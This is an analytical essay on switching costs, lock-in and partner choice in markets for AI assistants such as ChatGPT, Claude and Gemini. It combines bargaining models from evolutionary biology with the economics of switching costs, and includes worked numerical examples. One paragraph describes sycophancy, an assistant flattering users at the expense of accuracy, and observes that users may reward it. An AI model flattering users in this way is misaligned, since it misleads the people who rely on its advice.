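# Outside options, switching costs and lock-in in markets for AI assistants

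## What it means to be able to leave an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, writes text and code, and carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them for help with medical worries, tax returns and unfinished contracts, and often cannot tell whether the answers are good. Competition could protect these users if a provider that overcharged them, misused what they typed or told them only what they liked to hear lost them to a provider that behaved better.

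The hope rests on what biologists and social scientists call partner choice: selecting whom to deal with, and leaving a partner who treats one badly. Baumard et al. (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, trace the human sense of fairness to it. They argue that a person with no other possible partner will accept a lopsided split of what the two produce together, because almost any deal is better than having no partner, and so the lopsided split can last. If he has other partners to choose from, he will refuse it. On this account, fairness depends much more on the two sides having equal opportunities outside the deal than on how hard each can bargain inside it. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, extend the point to plants, fish and bacteria, among which the mere possibility of choosing another partner can sustain a trade that cheating would otherwise ruin,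 even without courts to enforce it.

Partner choice leads to fair treatment only if the choosers can compare partners and leave them. That may not be true of a person with two years of conversations stored in ChatGPT, or of a company whose invoices pass through an assistant every night.

### A household, a firm and some terms

A parent has paid for ChatGPT for two years. It has helped her with school letters, a child's allergy and the family budget, and it has stored a good deal about all three. She hears that another assistant might suit her better. Her switching cost is whatever she would lose or spend in the move, whether money, time, data, skill or reliability. Her outside option is what she would get by leaving, minus that cost. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) attributes switching costs to investments that suit only the current seller, which the buyer has to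 make again for the next one. Here the investment is mostly the work of telling ChatGPT about her family.

She doesn't have to retype them all. Google's *ICYMI*, a short guide for new Gemini users, provides a prompt to paste into her old assistant. The assistant then writes a summary of her preferences, which she can paste into Gemini. She can also download an archive of her old chats and upload it. Shanklin's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (2026) calls that switch simple for people who know where to look.

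The effort of finding out whether Claude or Gemini would serve the parent better is a search cost. Search costs affect a buyer's first purchase as well as later ones, which is one reason Farrell and Klemperer distinguish them from switching costs. They also discuss goods whose quality a buyer learns only by using them, and an assistant is surely such a good, at least in part. The parent will learn more from a week of asking real questions than from any product page. She could spend that week multihoming, which means using two or more providers in the same period (using only one is single-homing). Multihoming makes comparison easy, since she can put the same question to both. It reduces her switching cost less if the family history is still stored in only one of them.

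Firms have more money at stake when they switch, and the amounts are easier to calculate. *Captivitatea într-un ecosistem AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech about being captive to an AI supplier, gives an invented example of a company that pays €6,000 a month for its AI platform and is offered a comparable service for €4,000. Moving would cost €24,000 in staff time (400 hours at €60 an hour) and €8,000 to run both platforms side by side for two months. At a saving of €2,000 a month, the company would need sixteen months to recover the €32,000. A finance director looking three years ahead should therefore switch, but one looking only one year ahead should stay, even though the company would keep paying 50% more than the rival charges for a comparable service.

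The second director's position is lock-in: switching costs are high enough that a customer stays although another provider would serve better. In symbols, let *v* be the value of staying, *w* the value the customer would get from the rival, and *s* the cost of moving. The outside option is *w* − *s*, and lock-in is the case where

*w* > *v* > *w* − *s*.

The current provider can raise its price or neglect its service until *v* falls almost to *w* − *s*, and the customer will still gain nothing by leaving. Over a one-year horizon, Playtech's imaginary supplier could raise its monthly charge from €6,000 to about €6,660 and still keep the account. Whether real suppliers do this depends on bargaining and competition, so it can't be determined from the inequality alone.

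### What there is to lose

Farrell and Klemperer's examples of switching costs include equipment, time spent learning a product, loyalty schemes such as frequent-flyer programmes, and psychological attachment to a product one has already chosen. For AI assistants, most switching costs fall into five categories.

- Data. Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), in *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, separate the chat history, which is the raw transcript, from the memory, which is the profile of the user that the assistant has built up from it.
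- Learning. People get used to how an assistant likes a request phrased and where it tends to go wrong, and office staff reorganise their day around it.
- Integration. A firm connects the assistant to its own software. As Playtech points out, the company can own every one of its files and still be unable to rebuild the service that made them useful, because the rules for handling an odd invoice exist only in the supplier's settings.
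- Contract. Large customers often promise a supplier a certain amount of spending. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* mentions such a commitment, part of which eligible customers can put toward partners' products.
- Trust. Someone who has checked an assistant against a hundred familiar cases knows roughly when to believe it. With a new assistant the checking starts again.

Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer does not incur again when returning to a former seller, from transactional costs, which recur with every switch. A person who has learned to use both ChatGPT and Claude can move between them without further study. Transferring an assistant's memory of her is a transactional cost, because new conversations accumulate in whichever assistant she is using.

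### Who gets to decide

The parent in the example chooses the assistant, pays for it and uses it. This is the normal case for a consumer app, and the simplest of the four ways in which people get an assistant. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a free plan with limited memory and paid plans called Go and Plus, with longer memory on Go. An unhappy subscriber can stop paying, but she would have to move the longer memory she has been paying for.

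In a workplace subscription, the employer buys accounts for its staff, so the people who use the assistant usually did not choose it. OpenAI's *Inviting and managing your team* (2025) describes three roles in a ChatGPT workspace. Owners control billing, settings and identity management, admins add and remove users, and everyone else is a member. According to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*, owners and admins also set the defaults for their colleagues' new chats. A member who thinks the assistant is careless or evasive can complain to the owner or use it less, but she cannot move the contract to another provider.

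An employee's work does not go with her either. Under the terms in OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Business*, the organisation owns and manages the conversations and files in its Enterprise workspace. Some organisations require a new member to merge her personal workspace into the company's. She cannot undo the merger, and it gives the company control of her earlier chats too. If she keeps a separate personal account, she can switch between the two on one screen, but OpenAI does not carry chats, files or settings across. She may therefore have a good outside option for personal use but none for her job.

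The third way is the API, the interface through which a firm's own software sends requests to a model. The firm pays by the token, a fragment of text. The firm that writes the software, often a few of its engineers, decides which model to use. People who use the finished product, such as customers of a travel site with a chat window, may not know which model answers them. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe this market as a chain: creators train the models, inference providers run them on their own computers, and aggregators such as OpenRouter offer many providers' models through one interface. An aggregator lowers the switching cost because the firm connects its software only once. OpenRouter also lets a developer name a fallback model in advance, but someone still has to find out whether the fallback gives equally good answers.

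Finally, an assistant may come bundled with another product. Microsoft sells Copilot with its office software, Google puts Gemini into Android phones, and the big cloud companies offer models to firms that already rent computing from them. The assistant is then chosen by whoever bought the phone, office suite or cloud contract, who may not have been thinking about assistants. A bundled assistant is easy to ignore, but to stop paying for it, a firm may have to give up its spreadsheets and email. The relevant switching cost is therefore that of the whole bundle, for which the customer can have poor alternatives even when there are excellent alternatives to the assistant.

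### Leaving the company, the product or the model

"Leaving ChatGPT" can mean leaving a company, a product or a model. OpenAI is the company, ChatGPT is its app, with its own menus, plans and memory, and GPT-5.5 is one of the models that have produced the app's answers. A user who leaves OpenAI also loses the app. But a subscriber who picks a different model from the menu keeps both the app and the company, and a programmer who gives up the app for OpenAI's API is still OpenAI's customer and may still use the same model. Demirer and colleagues note that Anthropic offers Claude through Microsoft, Google and Amazon as well as on its own platform, so a firm can stop buying from Anthropic directly and keep using Claude. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters its maker has published, so a customer can keep the model while dropping every company that sold access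 to it.

A provider can also withdraw a model from users who haven't left. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying subscribers objected, saying they wanted more time to adapt their work and preferred the older model's warmth. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o for good on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It also said the complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By 11 March it had removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT as well. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, users' stored conversations remained and continued with newer models, and programmers could still use the retired models through the API.

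A company can also change the product around a model, or change the model itself but keep its name. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* describes an update to the style of one model's answers, the removal of a text-editing side panel from two models, and the retirement of two older models, one with 30 days' notice and the other with 90. Business customers sometimes get longer. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited period in which workspaces can keep using certain older models if their routines depend on them.

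None of this is necessarily bad treatment, and a newer model is often better. But it complicates the idea of choosing a partner. Someone who tried three assistants and settled on the most candid chose a model's behaviour, but she has an account with a company. If the behaviour changes, she has to judge it again, with her chats, habits and payments already in place.

### What would count as fair

Baumard et al. define fairness as each side benefiting in proportion to what it puts in, so that someone who invests three units where the other invests one gets three times the return. This works for hunters who share a carcass, but it is hard to apply to a subscriber and a software company, whose contributions have no common measure. For assistants, it is more practical to ask several separate questions. Is the price close to that of a comparable service? Does the assistant give honest answers,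 including about its own mistakes? What does the provider do with private conversations? Does the service work when the user needs it, and does it behave consistently from month to month? Is the advice in the user's interest?

Advertising is relevant to the last of these. When OpenAI launched its cheaper subscription, it planned to test advertisements in the free and Go plans in the United States and to keep the more expensive plans ad-free (*Introducing ChatGPT Go*). Advertisements may not change the assistant's advice, but they bring in a third party that pays for users' attention, and a user who wants to avoid that has to pay more or go elsewhere.

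Users can see some of these things much more easily than others. The price is on the website and an outage is hard to miss, but misuse of data may never come to light, and dishonesty is hard to catch for someone who doesn't already know the answer. Bad advice can even feel like good treatment. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, may be the reason someone stays. Users who leave a blunt assistant for a flattering one are exercising partner choice in a way that rewards sycophancy.

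The customer who can leave is also not always the user whose treatment is at stake. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns staff that a workplace administrator may be able to read, export and audit what they type into their accounts. An employer with legal duties to meet could reasonably consider this access good service and renew the contract because of it. An employee who asked the assistant about a health problem would see it differently, but she has no contract to cancel.

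## What models of partner choice predict when leaving is costly

For about two decades, most biologists who modelled cooperation between unrelated animals assumed that neither partner could leave. Their standard model was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can answer cheating with cheating, and that threat can keep both honest. The threat has much less effect on how they divide the benefits, so the lopsided splits that Baumard et al. describe can last.

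Biological market theory, which Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed in the 1990s, centres on partner choice. *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?* (Noë, 2016) describes a typical market, in which traders belong to classes, such as plants and their insect pollinators, and each class has something the other wants. Members of one class pick partners by what they expect to gain from them. Members of the other class compete to be picked by offering more or asking for less, and the rate of exchange moves with supply and demand. Cheats do badly as a side effect of this choice. A reef fish that switches to another cleaner does so to get a better cleaning, whether or not the old cleaner suffers.

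Hammerstein and Noë present this as an extension of the older models, since losing a customer gives a partner a reason to behave better whether or not the customer meant it as punishment. But the extension works only while someone can leave. Noë counts time, energy, the work of assessing strangers and the risk of meeting a predator as search costs. If these costs keep both sides from switching, and the trade still benefits both, the two have to deal with each other and can discipline each other only by retaliating.

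Partners that are stuck together can still do well. Some acacia trees feed and house ants that defend them against plant-eaters. The ants have lost the ability to digest ordinary sucrose and depend on the tree's special nectar, while the tree has stopped making the chemical defences that related species put in their leaves. Hammerstein and Noë argue that this mutual dependence protects the trade, because each side suffers if the other does. If only the ants were dependent, the tree would gain much less from feeding them.

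In most real relationships, people can leave, but not freely. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022), in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, suggest that people estimate how easily others can change partners and adjust their behavior accordingly. Among 1,039 participants in the United States and Japan, those who thought that people around them in their everyday lives had many chances to form new relationships returned more in a trust game and punished less. A cue about switching partners within the game had no such effect, although participants noticed it.

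### An offer that the other side can refuse

Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard turned the idea into a model of how two partners divide a gain. They started from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about the payoff should therefore accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knows this should offer very little.

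André and Baumard (2011), in *Social opportunities and the evolution of fairness*, changed what happens after a refusal. DeScioli (2013) summarizes the revised game in *Does market competition explain fairness?*. A responder who refuses meets a new partner and has a 50% chance of being the proposer this time. If changing partners costs nothing, each player can expect half the gain from the next encounter before the roles are known, because both have the same chance of proposing and together they receive the whole gain. A responder will therefore refuse any current offer below half. The proposer gains nothing by offering less, because no other responder would accept it either.

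When changing partners is costly, the next encounter is worth less than half to the responder once the cost of switching is subtracted, so the responder will accept an offer of less than half. DeScioli reports that offers in André and Baumard's simulations depended on the cost of switching and approached 50% as that cost approached zero.

This works even if the responder never leaves. In the final state, every offer is just good enough to accept, so an observer would see no switching. If nobody switches in a market, it could be because everyone gets a fair deal or because everyone is trapped.

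### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what happens when leaving is more costly for one side than the other. It uses the standard random-proposer bargaining model from economics, which is closely related to André and Baumard's model. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from their papers.

A user and a provider can together produce a gain of 1 over what they would have with no deal. The provider proposes how to divide it. If the user refuses, both find new partners and face the same situation again, but the user keeps only a fraction *d* of what she gets next, and the provider keeps only a fraction *e*. In the new pairing, the user proposes the division with probability *q*, and otherwise the new provider does.

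Let *U* be the share that the user can expect from a new pairing, so that a provider can expect 1 − *U*. By refusing today's offer she would get *dU*. A provider who wants her to accept therefore offers her *dU* and no more. When the user names the split, she offers the provider *e*(1 − *U*) by the same reasoning and keeps the rest. Her expected share averages the two cases:

*U* = *q*[1 − *e*(1 − *U*)] + (1 − *q*)*dU*

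If leaving is equally costly for both, so that *e* = *d*, this reduces to *U* = *q*, and the provider offers her *d* × *q*. With an even chance of naming the terms next time, she is offered 0.40 when *d* is 0.8, and her offer approaches 0.50 as *d* approaches 1. If the costs differ, the solution is

*U* = *q*(1 − *e*) / [*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)]

Here 1 − *d* is the fraction the user loses by moving, and 1 − *e* is the fraction the provider loses. Suppose the user still keeps 0.8 but the provider now keeps 0.95. With *q* at 0.5, *U* is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20, and the provider offers her 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16.

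| User keeps after a move | Provider keeps | Chance that the user sets terms next time | Offer to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly 1 | nearly 1, with equal losses | 0.5 | nearly 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.5 | about 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The user's cost of leaving is the same in the second and third rows, but her offer falls by more than half in the third because losing her costs the provider less. In the fourth row both costs are a tenth of those in the third, yet she hardly gains, because leaving still costs her four times as much as it costs the provider. The split therefore depends mainly on the relative costs of leaving. Absolute costs have a smaller effect, through how much either side can extract when it is the one naming the terms. A tool that makes moving easier for users would help them a good deal if the provider's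 costs stayed the same, but much less if replacing a user became easier in the same proportion.

The last row resembles the situation of a person who signs up for an assistant on posted terms and never gets to propose any. Each provider offers *d* times what the next would offer, and the next provider reasons in the same way, so the offer must equal *d* times itself. When *d* is 0.8, only an offer of zero meets that condition. Even a very small cost of leaving reduces the user's share to zero. She is then no worse off than she would be without any assistant, but the provider keeps all of the gain.

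The result also depends on the user meeting one provider at a time. If she could compare two binding offers at once, each provider would have a reason to outbid the other, as in Noë's markets, and she could do well without proposing anything.

### When one side is always stronger

André and Baumard's result depends heavily on the assumption that both players have the same prospects elsewhere. But if strength or wealth lets someone set the terms today, it will probably let him set them tomorrow too. Debove, Baumard and André (2015) later raised this objection in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, which calls the biological plausibility of equal outside options "highly debatable" and drops the assumption.

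In the simulations, some individuals were strong and others weak. In the harshest version, a strong individual who met a weak one always made the offer, and strong individuals began by offering weak ones nothing. Individuals who changed partners lost time, but waiting for a better offer mattered little if partnerships lasted long and new partners turned up quickly. Under those conditions, offers rose over thousands of generations to nearly half. They stayed very low when waiting meant a large loss.

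The weak did well because they could also deal with each other. Two weak partners are equally likely to make the offer, so each can expect half on average, and a strong individual has to offer a weak partner as much as that partner could expect by refusing. Let *x* be the proportion of weak individuals, *G* what a weak individual can expect from the next encounter, and *d* the fraction of that value left after refusing. Then *G* = *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)*dG*, and a strong individual offers *dG*. When half the population is weak, the offer is 0.49 if refusing loses 1% of the value and 0.33 if it loses 20%. When only one in twenty is weak, the offers are 0.42 and 0.08. A rare good alternative protects people almost as well as a common one, provided they lose little by waiting for it.

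This is perhaps the most encouraging result for users of AI assistants, because a single acceptable alternative that lets them keep a decent share of the gain could discipline the other providers. For a firm with the right staff and hardware, an open-weight model might be that alternative. But the protection weakens quickly as switching costs rise, and fastest when good alternatives are few.

Debove and colleagues also note that fairness would not evolve in their model if strong individuals could force a partner to stay. The strong have an advantage within an encounter but cannot stop the weak from dealing with one another. The paper argues that guarding a partner is rarely worthwhile, because it leaves an animal or person little time for anything productive. A software company does not face this limit. It can write an exclusive contract once, or store a customer's history in a form that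 no rival can use, and the restriction applies to every customer without constant monitoring.

### Why choosy users need providers that differ

Baumard et al. separate the question of how partners divide a gain from the question of how much effort they put into producing it, and they credit earlier biologists with answering the second. *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2008) uses evolutionary simulations to explore how generosity and pickiness can increase each other.

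In the set-up that Bownds (2008) describes in *Coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, each individual inherits two traits. Cooperativeness, *x*, is the effort it puts into producing benefits for its partner, and choosiness, *y*, is the lowest *x* it will accept in a partner. Neither trait changes in response to how the partner behaves. Pairs play repeated rounds. After each round, either individual can leave, and those who separate get new partners at random.

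Effort reduces an individual's payoff, so in any one round an individual does best if its partner does most of the work. When no one is choosy, lazy individuals do better than generous ones. Once a few individuals refuse lazy partners, generous ones keep their partnerships, while lazy ones repeatedly have to find new partners, which reduces their payoff. Generosity then becomes an advantage and spreads, which makes it worthwhile to be even choosier because better partners are available. Yam adds in *Choosiness for Cooperation* that generosity and choosiness rise together when individuals play many rounds, which corresponds to a long life.

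Partner choice rewards good partners only if partners differ and the cost of searching is low relative to the time left to benefit from a new partner. Suppose someone's present partner provides a benefit of 3 a round, the average alternative provides 5, and a search costs 6. Switching gains her 2 a round, so she benefits from leaving if she has more than three rounds ahead of her. If the average alternative also provides 3, she loses by leaving however many rounds remain, even if the search costs almost nothing.

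Baumard et al. illustrate why partner choice needs variation with a population in which everyone hunts rabbits. Hunting stags together might be better for all, but nobody can choose a stag hunter if there are none. They argue that real populations always vary to some degree, so comparing partners is always worthwhile. That seems right for animals and people, but it is less certain for a market with a handful of assistants whose makers watch and copy one another. If every provider handled private conversations equally badly, a user who cared about privacy could not reward a better one by switching. Successful choice can also undermine itself, because users have less reason to keep checking once the bad providers have gone.

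Search costs may affect how much effort partners make less than they affect how the gains are split. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, ran simulations in which individuals chose partners by reputation, and then made choosiness risky. When each rejection halved an individual's chance of getting to play, cooperation was still about 80%. When each rejection cut the chance to a tenth, cooperation was 72%, although only 37% of individuals were still choosy. So a choosy minority can keep partners cooperative for everyone. Users who never compare assistants could likewise benefit from those who do, as long as providers treat both alike.

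### Good behaviour that nobody sees

These models mostly assume that partners can tell how well they are being treated. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, considers what happens when they cannot. Two individuals cooperate over many rounds, and in each round one of them may drop out, for example through injury or bankruptcy. The other can give up some of its own payoff to reduce that risk. This help may be worth giving even if nobody finds out about it, because it makes losing a valuable partner less likely.

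Write *g* for the gain from each round of cooperation, *r* for the chance that the partner is still there for the next round, *h* for the amount by which help raises that chance, and *a* for the cost of helping. Let *f* be the chance of finding an equally good replacement if the partner drops out. Secret help pays when

(1 − *f*) × *h* × *g* / (1 − *r*) > *a*

Help is worth less when the partner is easier to replace. With *g* = 2, *r* = 0.3, *h* = 0.5, *a* = 1 and no replacement available, secret help returns 1.43 for a cost of 1. If there is an even chance of a replacement, it returns only 0.71, so a self-interested partner should not help.

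When others can see the help, however, the chance of finding a new partner can increase its return. If both the partner and a possible replacement would stop cooperating with anyone who refused to help, visible help in the same example returns 2.29 when no replacement is available and 2.57 when there is an even chance of one. The return is higher because helping also keeps the replacement willing to cooperate. Barclay finds that easy partner choice encourages visible help only if onlookers are likely enough to treat a failure to help as cheating. Otherwise it reduces visible help too.

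For an AI assistant, the helper is the provider and the partner in need is the user. Barclay's *f* measures how easily the provider can replace her, the same thing that reduced her share in the bargaining example. A provider with plenty of new customers has reason to do well on what those customers can check, such as price, speed and how pleasant the answers are. It has less reason to spend money on securing stored chats or correcting an error she will never notice. Lock-in could help her a little, because a provider that expects to keep her for ten years has more to lose if she comes to harm. That works only if the harm would stop her paying, and many harms from bad advice would not.

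### Is a market split a fair split?

In his comment on Baumard et al., DeScioli objects that bargaining power is different from fairness. In his example, only two of three people can work together to carry out treasure. Annie and Betty can carry $8 million, Annie and Cathy $6 million, and Betty and Cathy $4 million. In a stable division, Annie gets $5 million, Betty $3 million and Cathy $1 million if they are in the pair that forms, because anyone who got less could do better with the person left out. If Betty and Cathy could carry $6 million instead of $4 million, Cathy would get $2 million when working with Annie, even though she and Annie carry no more than before. DeScioli asks whether a share that depends on a third person's strength is fair.

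People often think market outcomes are unfair. They object when a shop raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, and they were outraged when hotels charged more after the attacks of 11 September 2001. DeScioli argues that if fairness were simply what the market yields, unregulated capitalism should seem perfectly fair to everyone.

Baumard et al. reply that good partners do not exploit every temporary advantage. A shopkeeper could charge more after a blizzard, and customers could demand a lower price after a dry winter. But each side does better over the years with a partner it can trust not to exploit such conditions, so reputation favours a steady price that covers costs. On this view, fairness reflects what people could get elsewhere over the long run, and a temporary shortage changes it very little.

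The reply explains the snow shovel case fairly well, but it depends on repeat business and on customers talking to each other. The shopkeeper avoids raising the price because customers will remember next winter. The same concern would deter a provider from quietly giving its most dependent users worse terms only if others heard about it. The reply also doesn't fully address the case of Cathy, whose prospects are permanently poor. Someone with lasting disadvantages in every partnership may get exactly what her outside options justify and still have grounds for complaint.

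DeScioli also disputes that equal splits require outside options. John Nash showed in 1950 that two bargainers without outside options could agree on equal shares, and Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers may settle on an even division simply because it stands out. Baumard et al. reply that Nash derived his solution from conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, so it cannot show that self-interested partners would reach it. Against Schelling, they argue that the fair division is uneven when one partner has done more of the work, and that an uneven division stands out only to people who already care about fairness. These are good answers about where a sense of fairness came from, but people who have that sense, for whatever reason, might still treat a captive partner decently.

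DeScioli also criticized the evidence for the model, because in 2013 its creators had not tested its plainest prediction, that offers and judgments of fairness will change with the cost of switching. They have since studied partner choice in the laboratory (Debove, André and Baumard, 2015, *Partner choice creates fairness in humans*).

### From fish and foragers to software companies

Some of this applies fairly directly to AI assistants. Users choose among providers, providers compete to be chosen, and the products are hard to judge before use. Noë describes the same difficulty with flowers, whose petals advertise nectar that may not be there. Hammerstein and Noë contrast biological trade with the complete contracts of conventional economics, which cover everything that matters to the traders and cost nothing to enforce. An assistant's terms of service are far from complete. They can specify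 a price but can hardly specify how candid an answer about a rash will be, so users depend on the provider's incentives for candor, much as a reef fish depends on the cleaner fish's incentives for good service.

The roles are a worse fit, because the models let players switch roles and a household that uses ChatGPT will never be in OpenAI's position. A baboon may grant others access to food while it is dominant and groom them for access when it is not, and André and Baumard's players likewise take turns making offers. Debove and colleagues accept that fixed classes make sense for trade between species, and in such markets the terms follow supply and demand, with no particular tendency toward an equal split. Large firms are a partial exception. A bank that invites several providers to bid can set some of the terms itself, which in the worked example means a *q* above zero.

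Providers also differ from animals in capacity, which can favour the user. An animal that loses one partner has time for another, so the new partner makes up for the old. A provider with spare computing power could have served both customers, so it loses income when a user leaves. In the worked example, the provider would then keep nothing after a refusal, and with *q* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.8 the user's offer would rise from 0.16 to 0.67. When computing power is scarce, a departing customer makes room for the next one and the provider's position is strong again. Spare capacity does not help a user with no say over the terms, whose share in the example is zero either way. A company that posts one price for millions of people could lose many of them at once if the price is bad, but it will set that price with the users who might leave in mind, and users who cannot leave get whatever protection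 this provides.

That protection disappears if the provider can tell the two groups apart. In McNamara's model, each individual is equally cooperative with every partner, so a stingy one cannot hide it from the next partner. But a company can offer new customers a discount while raising prices for long-standing ones. It also has good information about which users have years of stored conversations and which arrived last week.

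Natural selection changes a population because some individuals have more offspring than others. A model such as GPT-5.5 has no offspring and loses nothing when a user cancels. Its successor behaves differently only if people at the company notice the cancellations, guess the reason correctly and change the training. They can do this much faster than evolution could, without waiting for a better variant to arise by chance, but they can also guess wrong or respond to a different signal. OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o followed complaints from subscribers, so it is closer to the older models in which partners stay and protest than to any model in which they leave.

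## What the economics of switching costs predicts

A software company knows that a new subscriber will be less likely to leave next year than this year, so it is worth paying to attract her now. Rival providers can also bid for her. Much of the economics of switching costs studies how much of its later gains from a locked-in customer a provider has to give her in advance.

### Bargains first, higher prices later

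Farrell and Klemperer start from a model with two identical firms, one customer and two periods. The customer buys once in each period, and changing firms in between costs her *s*. Neither firm can promise in the first period what it will charge in the second.

Suppose two equally good assistants each cost their provider $120 a year to run for one user, and switching takes time and trouble that she would pay $60 to avoid. In the second year, the rival can't profitably charge less than $120, so her current provider can charge just under $180 and keep her, making a profit of about $60. Both providers can foresee this, so each would accept a first-year loss of up to $60 to win her, and competition pushes the first-year price down to $60. In symbols, if serving her costs *c*₁ in the first year and *c*₂ in the second, and her switching cost is *s*, she pays *c*₁ − *s* and then *c*₂ + *s*.

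Over the two years she pays $240, the same as she would have paid with no switching cost. This holds even if she has no foresight, as long as the providers do. So a price rise for established customers does not prove that lock-in has made them worse off, because an earlier discount may have offset it.

This depends on her receiving the full discount, though. If the assistant costs only $40 a year to run, the first-year price would have to be −$20, and a provider that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and left. If no provider goes below zero, she gets the first year free and pays $100 for the second, which is $20 more than it costs to serve her for both years. Providers may then spend that $20 on advertising, which would leave them with no extra profit and would not make up her loss. This case is relevant because free plans are common among assistants.

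| Yearly cost of serving the user | Switching cost | First-year price | Second-year price | Total paid | Total above cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $0 | $120 | $120 | $240 | $0 |
| $120 | $60 | $60 | $180 | $240 | $0 |
| $40, with no price below zero | $60 | $0 | $100 | $100 | $20 |

It also matters whether the people who benefit from an early discount are the ones who use the assistant. An employer may negotiate a low price for the first year, and its staff then have to live with any changes to the assistant in the third.

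Most subscriptions last longer than two periods. Farrell and Klemperer give a version in which new users arrive every year and new firms can enter freely. Let *φ* be the chance that a user is still in the market next year and *δ* the value today of a dollar next year. New users pay *c* − *φδs* and established users pay *c* + (1 − *φδ*)*s*, so the gap always equals the switching cost, *s*. With the first example's numbers and *φδ* at 0.8, new users pay $72 and established users pay $132. A provider loses $48 on each new user and recovers it at $12 a year from those who stay.

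A provider can also take its $60 by letting the service get worse, and a promise about price may then harm the user. Suppose the provider guarantees a second-year price of $120 but can promise nothing about quality. It can neglect the service until the user has lost $60 of value, and she will still stay. The provider probably saves less through neglect than she loses. If it saves $20, it will offer only $20 off the first year, so she pays $220 in total and loses $60 of value, which leaves her $40 worse off than with no guarantee. Farrell and Shapiro called this the principle of negative protection, which says that a customer who is going to be exploited anyway is better off if the exploitation is efficient.

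### Who pays more, and when

In these examples nobody switches. Some users do switch if switching costs differ between users and providers can't tell which users have low ones. Farrell and Klemperer describe a 1997 model by Chen in which each of two firms charges its own customers more than it charges the other's, and the customers with low switching costs move. With only two firms, the firms keep part of the extra profit. Taylor later showed that with three or more firms selling the same thing, at least two always compete for anyone willing to leave, so the firms pass the extra profit to customers in advance.

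Taylor also found that customers may switch partly to prove that they will. Someone who has left once has shown that her switching costs are low, so firms offer her better terms. A large buyer can get a similar effect by learning to use a second supplier, which removes the learning cost of moving. Loyalty discounts instead favor customers who stay, but Farrell and Klemperer say that economists have had difficulty explaining these discounts by real switching costs.

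Many providers post one price for everybody, so they have to choose between a high price, which earns more from established users, and a low one, which brings in new users. Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise that price on balance, because users think ahead. A user who will be stuck with her choice cares less about a discount this month than about how well the product will suit her for years. If she thinks the discount is temporary, or realises that a provider with many captive users will raise its price later, the discount attracts her less and the provider has less reason to offer it. Switching costs make her more responsive to a lower price only if she expects it to last longer than her current tastes.

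### When switching costs lower prices

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, disputed this. They modelled a market with no final period, in which products differ and lock-in is imperfect, and found that switching costs may lower long-run prices. They then fitted a richer model to data on orange juice and margarine, which people tend to keep buying from the same brand out of habit. In the published version of the paper, simulated prices were up to 18% lower with switching costs than without them.

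Cabral explains why in *Commentaries and Rejoinder* (2009). A switching cost lets a firm "harvest" its existing customers by charging them more. It also gives every firm a reason to "invest" in customers by charging less, because each sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely. As an invented example, suppose a small switching cost leads a user's current provider to raise its price by $1 and the challenger to cut its price by $1. If she is equally likely to buy from either, the average price she pays does not change. Each provider also cuts its price by 50 cents as an investment, so the average falls by 50 cents. But if her current provider makes the sale nine times out of ten, the $1 changes raise the average by 80 cents, and after the investment discount she pays 30 cents more on average.

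This gives two of the conditions that decide which theory applies. Switching costs have to be small, and the firms have to be about equally strong. When switching costs are large, Cabral finds that prices rise with them and eventually exceed what they would be without switching costs. Firms must also be patient, since a firm that cares little about next year has no reason to invest. Shin and Sudhir, also writing in *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, found that average prices in a two-period model first fall and then rise as switching costs grow. They use this result to explain why phone prices fell when American customers could take their toll-free numbers to another company: switching costs had probably been high enough that lowering them reduced prices.

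Dubé and his co-authors reply that two periods are too few to settle the matter. In the first period a firm has no locked-in customers to charge more, and in the second it has no future sales to invest in, whereas a real firm has to weigh higher prices now against future sales every month. This is a fair criticism of the model at the start of this section. The model explains well why bargains come before price rises, but it can't show what a mature market will charge.

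Later work mostly refines the conditions under which switching costs help or hurt competition. Cabral, in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, concludes that they make a market more competitive if it was already competitive, meaning that two sellers are nearly equal or that sellers are very patient, and less competitive if it was not. According to *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, a dominant firm charges more than its smaller rival and gradually loses share to it. Switching costs slow this loss. They also raise current prices if the firms are unequal enough, but favour competition once the firms are alike. *Costlier switching strengthens competition even without advertising* (2021) describes a market with a single round of sales in which costlier switching lowers prices because some buyers can leave the market and buy nothing.

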